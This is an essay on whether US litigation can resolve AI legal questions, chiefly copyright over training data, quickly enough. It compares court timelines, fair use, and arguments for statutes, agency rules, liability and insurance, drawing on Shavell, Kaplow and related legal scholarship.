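# Can courts deciding one case at a time keep pace with AI?

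## How lawsuits make rules, and what keeping pace would mean

Artificial intelligence raises legal questions that no statute explicitly answers. The best known is whether a company may train a model on copyrighted text without permission. In the United States the answer comes mainly from lawsuits, because a judge has to say what the law means in order to decide a dispute. The first US appeals court ruling on AI training and copyright came in September 2026, in a suit that Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, filed in 2020 against Ross Intelligence, a start-up with a rival AI search engine. Ross closed the search engine in 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

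By the time the judges ruled, the product had been off the market for about five years. Whether that means the courts failed to keep pace depends on how a lawsuit makes a rule for people outside it, and on what we measure.

### From complaint to precedent

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and which law that broke. The defendant usually answers with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every alleged fact were true. If the judge lets any of the case proceed, the parties move to discovery, exchanging documents and questioning witnesses under oath. Discovery in AI cases can be enormous. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), the Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend describes the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, where the two sides have fought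 over material ranging from training data to the records of millions of users' conversations.

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial. The judge may grant it only if no material fact is in dispute. Whatever is left goes to trial. The loser can appeal to one of 12 regional courts of appeals (a thirteenth handles patents and some other subjects), and whoever loses there can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

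Courts have ways to rule sooner. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that stops or compels conduct while the case is pending. Anthropic won one in 2026 against the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. A trial judge can also send a decisive legal question to an appeals court before the rest of the case is over, which is how the Ross case was appealed without a trial.

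Most of these rulings bind only the parties. Even after a trial judge decides a question no court has faced before, another judge in the same court can rule the other way. Precedent, a ruling that later courts must follow, comes from appeals. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) explains that a published appeal decision binds every federal trial court in that circuit, the group of states the appeals court covers, and generally binds later panels of that appeals court. Other circuits can disagree. Most appeals do not produce a published opinion. In fiscal year 2025, the regional appeals courts decided 24,318 cases on the merits and published 3,420 precedential opinions, about one for every seven cases.

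Only the Supreme Court can settle a question of federal law for all the courts in the country, and it chooses its cases. Parties filed 3,856 in its 2024 term; it decided 68 after argument. Often around 70% of its docket consists of apparent conflicts between lower courts, so a national answer may have to wait until two appeals courts have disagreed. Congressional Research Service counted 97 conflicts between circuits that arose or deepened in 2025 and were still open in July 2026. (Claims over personal injury mostly rest on state law, where each state's highest court has the last word for that state alone.)

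The official median for how long civil cases take is easy to misread because it includes many that end without a court deciding anything. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* puts it at 6.9 months from filing to disposition in the year to 30 June 2026. Of the 7,835 copyright suits that ended in the year to 30 September 2025, 3,314 ended without any court action and 21 reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. For civil cases that did go to trial, the median wait was 33.7 months.

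U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* sorts cases by the stage at which they ended. The three districts below are northern California and southern New York, where many of the large AI copyright suits are pending, and Delaware, where Thomson Reuters sued Ross.

| Stage at which the case ended | All districts | N. California | S. New York | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No court action | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
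| Court action, before pretrial | 18.8 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| During or after pretrial | 15.9 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 21.0 |
| Trial | 30.7 | 36.9 | 51.7 | 42.3 |

*Median months from filing to the end of a civil case, year to 30 September 2025.*

The odd national figure of 18.8 months is almost certainly an artefact of northern Florida, which closed 148,428 cases that year, two-fifths of the national total, at a median age of nearly four years. The bottom row is the most relevant to novel questions, though it covers only 87 cases in southern New York and 32 in northern California.

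An appeal then takes a median of 9.9 months from the notice of appeal to the final ruling, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4*, which mixes civil and criminal cases. Counted from the first filing in the lower court, the median is 33.9 months overall, 32.0 in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, 40.7 in the Third, which decided the Ross case, and 48.9 in the Second, which includes New York. U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* gives more recent figures for the appeal alone, covering the year to 30 June 2026: 11.5 months in the Ninth Circuit, 9.3 in the Third and 15.9 in the Second. At the Second Circuit's median pace from first filing, someone who files in Manhattan in December 2026 can expect an appeal ruling around the end of 2030. If the court publishes the ruling, it will bind federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

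### Why fair use turns on the facts

Most AI copyright suits depend on fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without permission. The Copyright Act lists four factors for a judge to weigh. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the material to a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The second is the nature of the copied work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a compilation of facts. The third is how much of the work the defendant took, and the fourth is market harm, the effect of the copying on the market for the original or on its value. The Act assigns no weights to the factors and sets no threshold at which a use becomes fair.

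The Ross decision shows how much the weighing depends on the facts of each case. Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion, to teach its system which passages answer a legal question. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Its system returned passages from existing opinions and generated no text of its own. The weighing would change if those facts did. A chatbot that composes answers competes differently with a legal database, and one that can recite whole chapters of a novel threatens the novelist more than one that cannot.

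Deciding one case at a time slows the process in two ways. First, the parties need discovery to gather evidence, particularly on market harm, where it includes sales figures, licensing deals and the opinions of each side's economists. Second, after a court rules, the next defendant can argue that its product works differently, and will sometimes be right.

### Statutes, agency rules and enforcement

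The alternative is to write the rule in advance. A statute applies to everybody in the jurisdiction from a fixed date. It can also create things a judge in an ordinary lawsuit cannot, such as a licensing scheme or a safe harbour, which protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Legislatures often leave the detail to an agency. A US agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule with the force of law. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court.

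The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses car brakes to show why this division of labour might help. A statute that requires anti-lock brakes excludes any other brake that works as well. A statute that sets a maximum stopping distance treats all brakes alike, but it disadvantages a future car that prevents deaths by some means other than stopping. A statute that only required people to preserve human life would cover any future car, but it would probably not change how any car is built. She proposes that the legislature set the goal and an agency with technical staff write the working rules, because the agency can usually revise them faster than a legislature can.

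Part of Bennett Moses's argument is now out of date because it relied on *Chevron*, the doctrine under which US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This let agencies clear up doubts without waiting for a judge. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Agencies can still write rules where a statute gives them the power, but judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means.

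Public authorities can also enforce existing laws, such as those against deceptive business practices. Like private litigation, enforcement deals with one defendant at a time. But a regulator can choose a case for its effect on the rest of the industry, whereas private plaintiffs sue over their own losses. Wilf-Townsend recommends rulemaking and enforcement, along with clear safe harbours and outside auditors, as alternatives or at least complements to private suits.

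### Four measures of pace

People who say that the law cannot keep up with technology seldom explain what keeping up would mean. Bennett Moses (2003) made that complaint in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* and defined keeping up as the rate at which lawmakers and judges clarify or amend the law once new conduct has made it unclear or unsuitable. Often the law doesn't need to change. Killing someone is murder, for example, whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Where the law does need to change, the word "rate" covers several different things.

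Docket time is the time from the filing of a lawsuit to a given ruling in it. It is the easiest figure to get, and court statistics measure something close to it. But it leaves out the time before anyone sues, and the ruling may bind only the parties to the case.

Settlement time runs from a technology's arrival on the mass market to the last decision by a court or legislature that changed its legal status. (The term doesn't refer to parties settling a lawsuit.) This measure is closer to what an industry and its critics experience, but it can be known only in hindsight. If the period for AI training began with ChatGPT in late 2022, it has not yet ended.

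Neither figure shows whether a ruling fits the technology in use by the time the court decides. The product may have changed even if the court takes only eighteen months, and a ruling that takes six years can still apply to the product's successor if the court chooses a principle that covers both.

The last measure is whether conduct changes before any ruling. A company might buy licences, filter its model's output or withdraw a product because it could later lose in court.

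These measures can give opposite results in a single case. The Ross case was slow by docket time, taking about six years to the appeal ruling in a circuit where the median is under three and a half. Yet the copyright owner got a quick change in conduct, since Ross shut its search engine the year after Thomson Reuters sued and some four years before a trial judge rejected its fair use defence. But Ross stopped because of the cost of litigation, and the lawyers would have cost as much if Ross had been in the right. Early changes in conduct are therefore much stronger evidence that lawsuits have force than that they push people towards what the law turns out to require.

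### Which problems courts can solve alone

How much the pace of courts matters also depends on the kind of legal problem. Bennett Moses looked at railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet, and found the same four kinds: a need for special laws, uncertainty about existing ones, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that have become obsolete.

Courts do best at resolving uncertainty about how the law applies. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex took effect. Under the existing rules, acceptance by telephone counted on receipt, while a different rule governed the post. Telex was instantaneous like a phone call but written like a letter. The judges applied the telephone rule. As Bennett Moses points out, courts are the default forum for such questions, since a judge cannot turn a case away because the law is unclear. But courts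 can answer inconsistently. The Illinois Supreme Court once held that railway lines were a kind of public thoroughfare and later held that they were not, finding for the railway both times.

When a rule covers too much or too little, how easily courts can fix it depends on who made it. Courts can change the common law, the rules that judges themselves have made. When businesses began keeping records on computers, print-outs failed the old test for admitting business records as evidence, and many courts changed the test. Courts have less room to adapt a statute. US disability law protected people whose condition "limits" a major life activity, and the Supreme Court read the present tense to exclude disabilities that people might develop later. That left people with a genetic risk but no symptoms largely unprotected until Congress passed a separate law in 2008.

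The same division applies to obsolete law. Judges abandoned their own maxim that a landowner owns the air up to the heavens, because it would have made every balloonist a trespasser. But they cannot repeal a statute when its premise no longer holds. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed giving them roughly that power. Bennett Moses rejects the proposal, arguing that truly obsolete statutes are too small a part of the problem to justify the increase in judicial power.

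Courts are weakest when a technology needs special laws. In 1890 American manufacturers built 94,787 new freight cars, and only 16,287 had train brakes, although brakes and automatic couplers would have saved many railway workers' lives. The courts had made this worse with a doctrine called assumption of risk, which left injured workers to bear the loss themselves and gave railways little reason to pay for the equipment. Congress had to pass a statute in 1893 to require the equipment and to remove that defence from railways that didn't use it.

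The dispute over AI training arises from uncertainty about how the existing fair use statute applies. Courts are best suited to this kind of problem, so copyright is a favorable test of whether they can keep pace with AI. Requiring developers of the most capable models to get a license or run safety tests before release would take special laws, which no plaintiff can win in a copyright suit.

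## The case for statutes and regulators

Wilf-Townsend thinks the courts have handled even copyright badly, though it should suit them. The main questions were clear by late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared: whether training on copyrighted work infringes, whether anyone owns the copyright in what a model produces, and who is liable if a user gets a model to produce something infringing. Raising them didn't require predicting where the technology was going. By May 2026, when he was writing, plaintiffs had brought 105 copyright suits against AI companies by one count, and the courts had resolved little.

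The suits had stalled for ordinary reasons. Some parties were still disputing which court should hear the case, and some judges had put off the legal question until discovery produced more facts. Other suits kept adding parties and issues. The New York Times's case had passed 1,300 docket entries and was still far from a final decision in the trial court.

Meanwhile the industry grew so much that four technology companies planned to spend about as much on AI in 2026 as Sweden produces in a year. Wilf-Townsend thinks this growth affects how judges rule. It creates reliance interests, meaning investments and habits built on the assumption that a practice is lawful. Fair use often leaves room for a plausible opinion either way, and he doubts that a judge with so much discretion will cripple a major industry. If he is right, the delay has made rulings in the AI companies' favor more likely, though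 no one decided that it should.

The evidence for this last step is thin. Wilf-Townsend points to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. Judge William Alsup ruled against the company over pirated copies and did not hold that training itself infringes. That fits the prediction, but a judge who thought training was fair use would have ruled the same way. The Ross appeal went against the AI developer four months after the essay came out, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because Ross had closed its search engine years earlier and hardly anyone's investment depended on the result. Testing the prediction would require an appeals court ruling on a developer whose failure would hurt the wider economy.

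Wilf-Townsend suggests that he would like training to count as fair use, and he thinks delay can hurt AI companies too. A hospital that cannot tell who would be liable for an AI system's mistakes may sensibly decide not to use one, so the wait for a ruling holds the technology back. Some people who don't want stricter rules also doubt the courts. R Street, a free-market think tank, criticises heavy reliance on lawsuits in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*.

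He mainly advises lawmakers against relying on private suits to establish the basic rules. He suggests agency rules and enforcement, safe harbours, outside auditors, and bright-line tests simple enough that a company knows in advance which side of the line it is on. Where private suits remain, legislatures could change court procedure to speed them up, and judges could put more weight on deciding quickly and less on having a complete record.

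Legislators would presumably also hesitate to shut down a large industry, but a statute could permit training and require payment for it through a compulsory licence, which allows use of a work without the owner's consent for a set fee. A judge applying fair use has to rule the copying lawful or unlawful, and can only soften the remedy.

It is less clear who would pass such a statute. Wilf-Townsend expects little from Congress at present, which leaves state legislatures and existing agencies. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that states enacted almost 150 AI bills in 2025. But states cannot change federal copyright law, so these bills do not resolve the question that has produced the most litigation.

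### What people do while they wait

People other than investors also come to rely on an unsettled rule. The legal scholar Ben Depoorter (2009) argued in *Technology and Uncertainty*, written when file sharing was the main dispute in copyright, that delay and uncertainty change how copyright owners and users behave, and that their behaviour then changes the law.

Some delay is inevitable, since lawmakers hold off when nobody yet knows a new technology's economic effects. Copyright law also relies heavily on open-ended standards such as fair use, so people have to guess at much of what it allows until a court applies them. Artists who overestimate what the law forbids leave out material they could have used, while others underestimate it and end up in court.

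The longer courts take to rule on a practice, the more attached its users become to it. Someone who has copied music freely for years experiences a ban as a loss, and enforcement against people who feel that way can backfire. Meanwhile, copyright owners stop waiting for the law and put technical locks on their works, which users then learn to break. If Depoorter is right, a ban imposed after six years will be harder to enforce than one imposed in the first year.

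This strengthens the case for deciding early, but another part of Depoorter's account complicates the case for having Congress decide. Courts reluctant to stretch old law often defer to Congress, where interest groups have more influence. If those groups can't agree on a compromise, the uncertainty lasts even longer.

Legislators writing an early statute would also have to act with limited knowledge. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and hard to change by the time they know more. In late 2022, legislators could clearly see the question about training data, but nobody could tell whether a market for training licences would develop, which bears directly on market harm. So Wilf-Townsend's first premise supports an early answer only if someone can easily revise it. That favours an agency rule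 over a detailed statute, and perhaps over a Supreme Court precedent.

### When paying for harm is not enough

An older argument for regulation would hold even if courts ruled overnight. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983) compared two ways to control the risk of accidents: liability, where people choose their own precautions and pay if they cause harm, and safety regulation, where the state tells them beforehand what precautions to take. Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, identified four considerations that determine which works better.

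The choice between liability and regulation depends first on who knows more about the risk. The owner of a backyard tree knows far more than any agency about whether it might fall on the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let the owner decide and pay for mistakes. An agency may know more when judging a risk takes expertise in epidemiology or ecology. Most AI expertise is inside the companies, which seems to favour liability.

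But liability can discourage companies from using that expertise. A developer that investigates a danger creates documents that a plaintiff can later use against it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. His concern carries extra weight because most of his article defends negligence, the duty to take reasonable care, as the best liability rule for AI.

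Shavell's second consideration is whether the injurer can pay. A dam collapse can cause losses far greater than the owner's assets, and the owner has no financial reason to prevent losses it could not pay for. The third is whether anyone will sue. Victims may not know who caused the harm, may discover it only decades later, or may each have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

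Administrative cost, the last of the four factors, favours liability because courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to check careful firms as well as careless ones.

Under these tests, copyright owners have little reason to want a safety regulator, since they are willing to sue and Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion settlement. The complaint about copyright is that answers come late, and a clear statute or faster procedure would deal with that. Shavell's argument matters more for physical and financial disasters, where even a fast court could leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

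### A $100 billion accident

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into a formula. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if one happens. Society does best when the firm minimises the total cost of care and accidents:

x + p(x) · h

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

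x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

Here q is the chance that the firm has to answer for the harm in court, and y is its assets. The formula uses min{h, y}, the smaller of h and y, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. If suit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the two formulas are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care, but otherwise it takes too little.

Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm by one percentage point. It is worth $1 billion to society (1% of $100 billion). The firm has only $20 billion with which to pay damages, and the chance of a successful suit is one half, so the precaution is worth $100 million to the firm (1% × ½ × $20 billion). If the precaution costs $300 million, society would gain $700 million on net, but the firm would lose $200 million and so would have no financial reason to buy it.

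Better courts would close only a small part of this gap. If victims were certain to sue and win, the precaution would be worth $0.2 billion to the firm. If the chance of a suit stayed at one half but the firm had $100 billion, the precaution would be worth $0.5 billion to the firm. If the harm were $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth $10 billion to society but still only $0.1 billion to the firm with $20 billion.

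Shavell's formula has no term for time, but slow courts would further weaken a firm's incentive to take precautions. If the judgment comes six years after the harm and includes no interest, a firm that discounts future costs at 10% a year will value the precaution at about $56 million.

Real firms have other reasons to be careful, such as keeping their customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that injure a firm's own customers than to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. Incentives can also get worse after a first disaster. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that already expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

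A legislature could require AI developers to carry insurance without telling them how to build their models. A firm with $20 billion is unlikely to buy $100 billion of cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would go towards losses that the firm could never pay itself. The United States has required operators of civilian nuclear plants to insure since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes a mandate for frontier developers that covers only catastrophic risks. It would encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual owned by its policyholders, and bar developers from insuring through their own subsidiaries. The insurer would then have reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. It would also have to price the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, which may be very hard.

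Even Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability at the centre of AI governance, writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate, and that the current US liability system is not set up for them. He proposes a form of punitive damages meant to make developers pay for some of that risk before a catastrophe occurs.

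### Statutory duties that plaintiffs can enforce

Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator knows how much harm firms could do on average but cannot tell which are more dangerous, so it sets the same standard for all. Relatively safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Regulation alone therefore works better than liability alone when suits are rare, when firms can pay little, or when firms are similar.

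Using both regulation and liability is usually better still. The regulator sets a minimum, and the fear of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms above it, so the minimum can be lower than it would have to be under regulation alone.

In Shavell's numerical example, a firm might cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with each amount equally common. Without lawsuits, a regulator would do best to make every firm spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how this amount changes when injured people can also sue.

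| Firm's assets | Chance of suit | Better tool if used alone | Best minimum spending on care when both are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the bottom row, liability is so weak that it adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard as if nobody could sue. The $100 billion accident is a more extreme version of that row. The model supports setting light duties and leaving the rest to lawsuits when harms are smaller and more traceable, but not when risks are that large.

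Van der Merwe and colleagues apply the mixed approach to frontier AI. A statute or agency would set safety duties, perhaps including tests for dangerous capabilities, and people who suffered harm could still sue. Under existing US law, if a firm breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance counts in the firm's favour but is not normally a complete defence, so a firm that meets every official requirement can still lose because it ignored a precaution that its competitors take.

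*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because US courts ask what a reasonable developer would have done.

The mixed approach also addresses Wilf-Townsend's complaint about delay. Without a statute, a court has to work out what reasonable care means for a technology that few people understand, with experts on both sides. If a statute requires a particular test before release, the court can start by asking whether the company ran it. The parties may still fight for years over causation and damages, but other companies don't have to wait for that ruling to learn their duty.

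Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects to giving liability a secondary role. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since both want to keep liability, though Weil also wants to strengthen it well beyond its current form.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers would submit to private certifiers that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models. The scheme combines two of Wilf-Townsend's remedies, outside auditors and a safe harbour, and would give companies the certainty he thinks they lack. But some victims could no longer sue a developer for failing to guard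 against misuse, even if the certifier had missed something obvious.

### What regulators get wrong

All of this assumes a competent regulator, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI will have one. A frontier developer knows much more about its models than an agency does. Liability seems to avoid this problem, since the company chooses the precautions and the state only has to assess the damage afterwards.

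That advantage applies mainly to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The usual American rule is negligence, so a judge or jury has to decide whether the company was careful enough. They need much of the technical knowledge a regulator needs, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many of the experts who could supply it have close ties to the companies. A court can study an accident that has already happened, while a regulator has to predict one but can demand information before anybody gets hurt.

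The effect of liability on a company also depends on the company's own estimate of the danger. If several developers are considering the same risky release, the one that goes ahead may simply be the most optimistic. A duty that applies to all of them doesn't depend on their optimism. An agency need not know the right design to impose such a duty, because it can require a company to test for a danger and report the results before the agency itself knows what the results should be. Ramakrishnan wants the law to make developers investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do it properly.

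The objection that industry can capture regulators is harder to answer. A company that wants weaker rules can focus on one agency, whereas lawsuits come before many judges and juries in different states. Statutes can also protect the firms that helped to shape them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which alarm about an invention leads to laws that entrench established firms and suppress experiments.

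Courts are not immune to this. Industry groups have long lobbied legislatures to limit tort suits, and the largest AI companies can afford to litigate everywhere. Private plaintiffs also have their own agendas. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) treats the current lawsuits as privately driven regulation that already determines who can seek redress and which harms count. Still, an agency that industry has captured does less damage if people can sue despite its approval, which is a good reason to be wary of safe harbours. Under Ball's scheme, a lax certifier would fail to stop a dangerous release and also remove one of the ways to make the developer pay for it.

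The remaining worry is that mistakes in statutes and regulations persist. Dickinson complains of brittle rules written for one technology, and the statute requiring anti-lock brakes that Bennett Moses describes is an example. Liability adapts better when practice is changing quickly, because a court can judge each accident by the precautions available at the time. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that even a conditional safe harbour could freeze safety practice, because a company that is immune once it meets the standard has less reason to do better.

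How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. If a required minimum is too low, lawsuits can make up some of the difference, at least for harms that companies can pay for. But lawsuits can't correct a rule that requires the wrong precaution. Companies have to follow it whatever a jury would think, usually until the agency or the legislature changes it.

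## The case for deciding one dispute at a time

A court's mistake usually reaches fewer people than a legislature's. If a trial judge in San Francisco misjudges how AI training affects the market for novels, the ruling binds only the parties. A mistaken appeals court ruling covers one circuit, while a mistaken federal statute covers the whole country until Congress has the votes to change it.

The legal scholar Luke McDonagh argued for patience at a London School of Economics panel on AI: "Don't rush into anything. The law is a very blunt tool". He worried about unforeseen downstream effects. González Salmerón (2025) quotes him in *Can Copyright Survive AI?* and adds that individual rulings can clarify the law over time without constraining innovation too early.

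Judges also work from evidence about a product that exists, and each side has money at stake and reason to expose the other's errors. Anderlini, Felli and Riboni quote Justice Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the ideal would be a code with a fitting rule for every situation, but that life is too complex for anyone to write one. The present disagreement over what an AI copyright statute should contain suggests he was right. González Salmerón reports that the Texas legal scholar Kevin Frazier wants broader fair use and statutory licensing, while Mark Lemley of Stanford suggests that generative AI may eliminate the need for copyright. If Congress acted today, it would have to choose from a very wide range of approaches.

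But the evidence in a lawsuit covers one product, which may not be typical. Ross's search engine generated no text of its own, so six years of litigation produced a detailed record on a kind of system that most of the later suits don't involve.

People on different sides of the copyright dispute defend this process. Danielle Coffey, head of the publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, called fair use "case by case, fact specific" at a March 2026 discussion reported in Axios' *Copyright protection in the AI era will be up to the courts*. Chris Lewis, who runs the advocacy group Public Knowledge, said his group had been trying to support the court process because copyright law already has a strong framework for protecting artists. Graham Ryan, a lawyer at Jones Walker, said each case adds new "guideposts".

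Those guideposts can point in different directions. The same report notes that two courts in one district ruled in the same week on similar questions of AI and fair use but gave different reasoning. This is useful to an appeals court, which can compare two worked-out answers, but much less useful to a company that has to decide what to train on next month.

Supporters also value fair use because Congress doesn't have to amend it for each new device. Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard Law School told the Harvard Gazette that fair use "was designed to be flexible and to handle new situations", and that it had done so quite well. González Salmerón cites the US Copyright Office for the same view, but the sentence she quotes is about whether anyone can own the copyright in what an AI system produces, so it doesn't show that the Office thought existing law was enough for disputes over training.

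Finally, a court has to rule on the dispute before it, as the English judges did with the telex, whereas Congress can let a bill die without a vote. But the parties can end a case by settling. Once Anthropic settled *Bartz*, no appeals court could use that case to decide whether training was lawful.

### Whether the law has fallen behind

All of this assumes that AI has left copyright law with a problem to solve. The legal researcher Lokesh Vyas questioned that assumption in *New Technology/New Copyright Policy* (2025). People have responded to new technologies, from the printing press to photocopiers to generative AI, by demanding changes to copyright. Vyas accepts that technology changes how people use information but denies that the law therefore has to change.

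He blames the habit of describing copyright as a balance between authors and the public. Anyone can claim that a new device upsets the balance, and nobody can measure it. Some people now want an exception that would let companies train AI on protected works, and others want a new right to payment. Both can say they are restoring the balance. The same thing happened in 1998, when Congress was considering adding 20 years to the copyright term. A committee majority defended the extension in the name of balance, and the minority objected that it would upset the balance.

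Inventions also do not automatically produce laws. Vyas points out that China had printing before Europe did but did not create the first copyright law. He wants people to ask whether a technology has disrupted anything at all, who says so, and whether the disruption is unwelcome.

A lawsuit forces people to address some of those questions, because the plaintiff has to identify what the defendant copied and the judge has to look at evidence of market harm, while a legislative committee can skip both. But Vyas doesn't champion the courts. Judges also talk about balance, and he finds the same habit in people who respond to a new technology by testing it against fair use. He also gives no test of his own for disruption. Whether chatbots reduce publishers' sales is a factual question, and if they do, publishers will want an answer however people came to frame the problem.

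### What it costs to decide later

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow explains what a legal system gains and loses by leaving a question to the courts. He distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody decides what the law requires. A 55 mph speed limit is a rule, because the lawmaker sets the limit before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, as is fair use, because a court decides afterwards whether the speed was excessive or the use was fair.

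A rule costs more to write than a standard because somebody has to study the problem in advance, but it costs less to use. Under a standard, everyone who wants to obey the law has to pay for advice on what a court might say, and the court then has to work out the answer. So the choice depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a detailed rule costs $20 million more to write than a standard and saves $100,000 in legal advice and court time whenever it applies. The rule pays for itself after 200 uses, but if the problem comes up only five times, the standard is far cheaper.

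AI training seems suited to a rule, because a great many developers have to decide what data they may use. They would also be more likely to follow a rule, since people are more willing to learn what the law requires when finding out is cheap. The main argument against a rule is that the technology may change. If it changes after the rule has been used 50 times, most of the $20 million spent on the rule will have been wasted.

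Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when somebody fills in the detail. A statute could treat search engines, chatbots and image generators differently, and a court could apply fair use crudely to all three. This corrects a common argument for standards, the one behind McDonagh's remark about blunt tools, that rules forbid too much or too little while standards fit each case. The real advantage of a court is that it decides later, when more people know what the technology does.

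Precedent narrows the difference between standards and rules over time. When an appeals court decides that a particular use is unfair, the standard becomes more like a rule for the next company that does the same thing. The legal system avoids spending resources on questions that never arise. But the first companies to face a question have to act without an answer, and one of them has to pay for the lawsuit that provides it.

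### When waiting pays

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a new law as an investment. A firm that builds a factory can't get its money back if demand collapses, so it may do better to wait for more information, even when the factory looks profitable today. A legislature is in a similar position. It can't recover what it put into a law that turns out badly, it doesn't know how circumstances will change, and it can usually act next year instead. But if it waits, it loses whatever good the law would have done in the meantime.

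Fagan and Khan list four conditions under which this model favours delay. The cost of lawmaking must be unrecoverable, the legal environment must be getting more certain, the value of the rule must be rising over time, and its immediate benefits must be small. Lawmaking on AI clearly meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, since researchers learn more about today's models while companies replace them with new ones. Authors who say they are losing income now would deny that the immediate benefits of a rule are small.

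This example shows how much depends on how quickly courts learn. Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that it could never repeal. Society would gain 10 a year from the rule if the technology is harmful, and lose 8 a year if it is harmless, because the rule would suppress something useful. The two possibilities are equally likely. The technology will last N years, and the courts need L years to learn whether it is harmful.

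Acting now has an expected value of

N × (½ × 10 − ½ × 8) = N

If the legislature waits, it gets nothing for L years. It then adopts the rule only if the technology has proved harmful, so waiting is worth

½ × 10 × (N − L) = 5(N − L)

or zero if the technology has gone by the time the courts have learned. Waiting wins when 5(N − L) is greater than N, which means when L is below 0.8N.

| Life of the technology (N) | Value of acting now | Value if courts need 2 years | Value if courts need 4 years | Value if courts need 6 years | Waiting wins if L is below |
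|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 16 years |
| 10 years | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 8 years |
| 5 years | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 4 years |
| 3 years | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 years |

*An illustration with invented gains and losses, not an estimate for AI.*

The Ross case took about six years, and the median time from first filing to an appeal ruling in the Second Circuit is roughly four years. At those speeds, waiting for a court ruling is easily the better choice for a technology that lasts 20 years, but if the technology lasts three, the ruling comes too late to be useful and even a rule adopted with partial information does better.

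The argument for waiting depends a good deal on what counts as the technology. A particular chatbot may last a year or two before its maker replaces it, but the practice of training models on other people's writing will probably last much longer. The argument is therefore much stronger if courts decide on grounds that carry over from one product to the next, because a ruling tied closely to one system's design may not stay useful for long.

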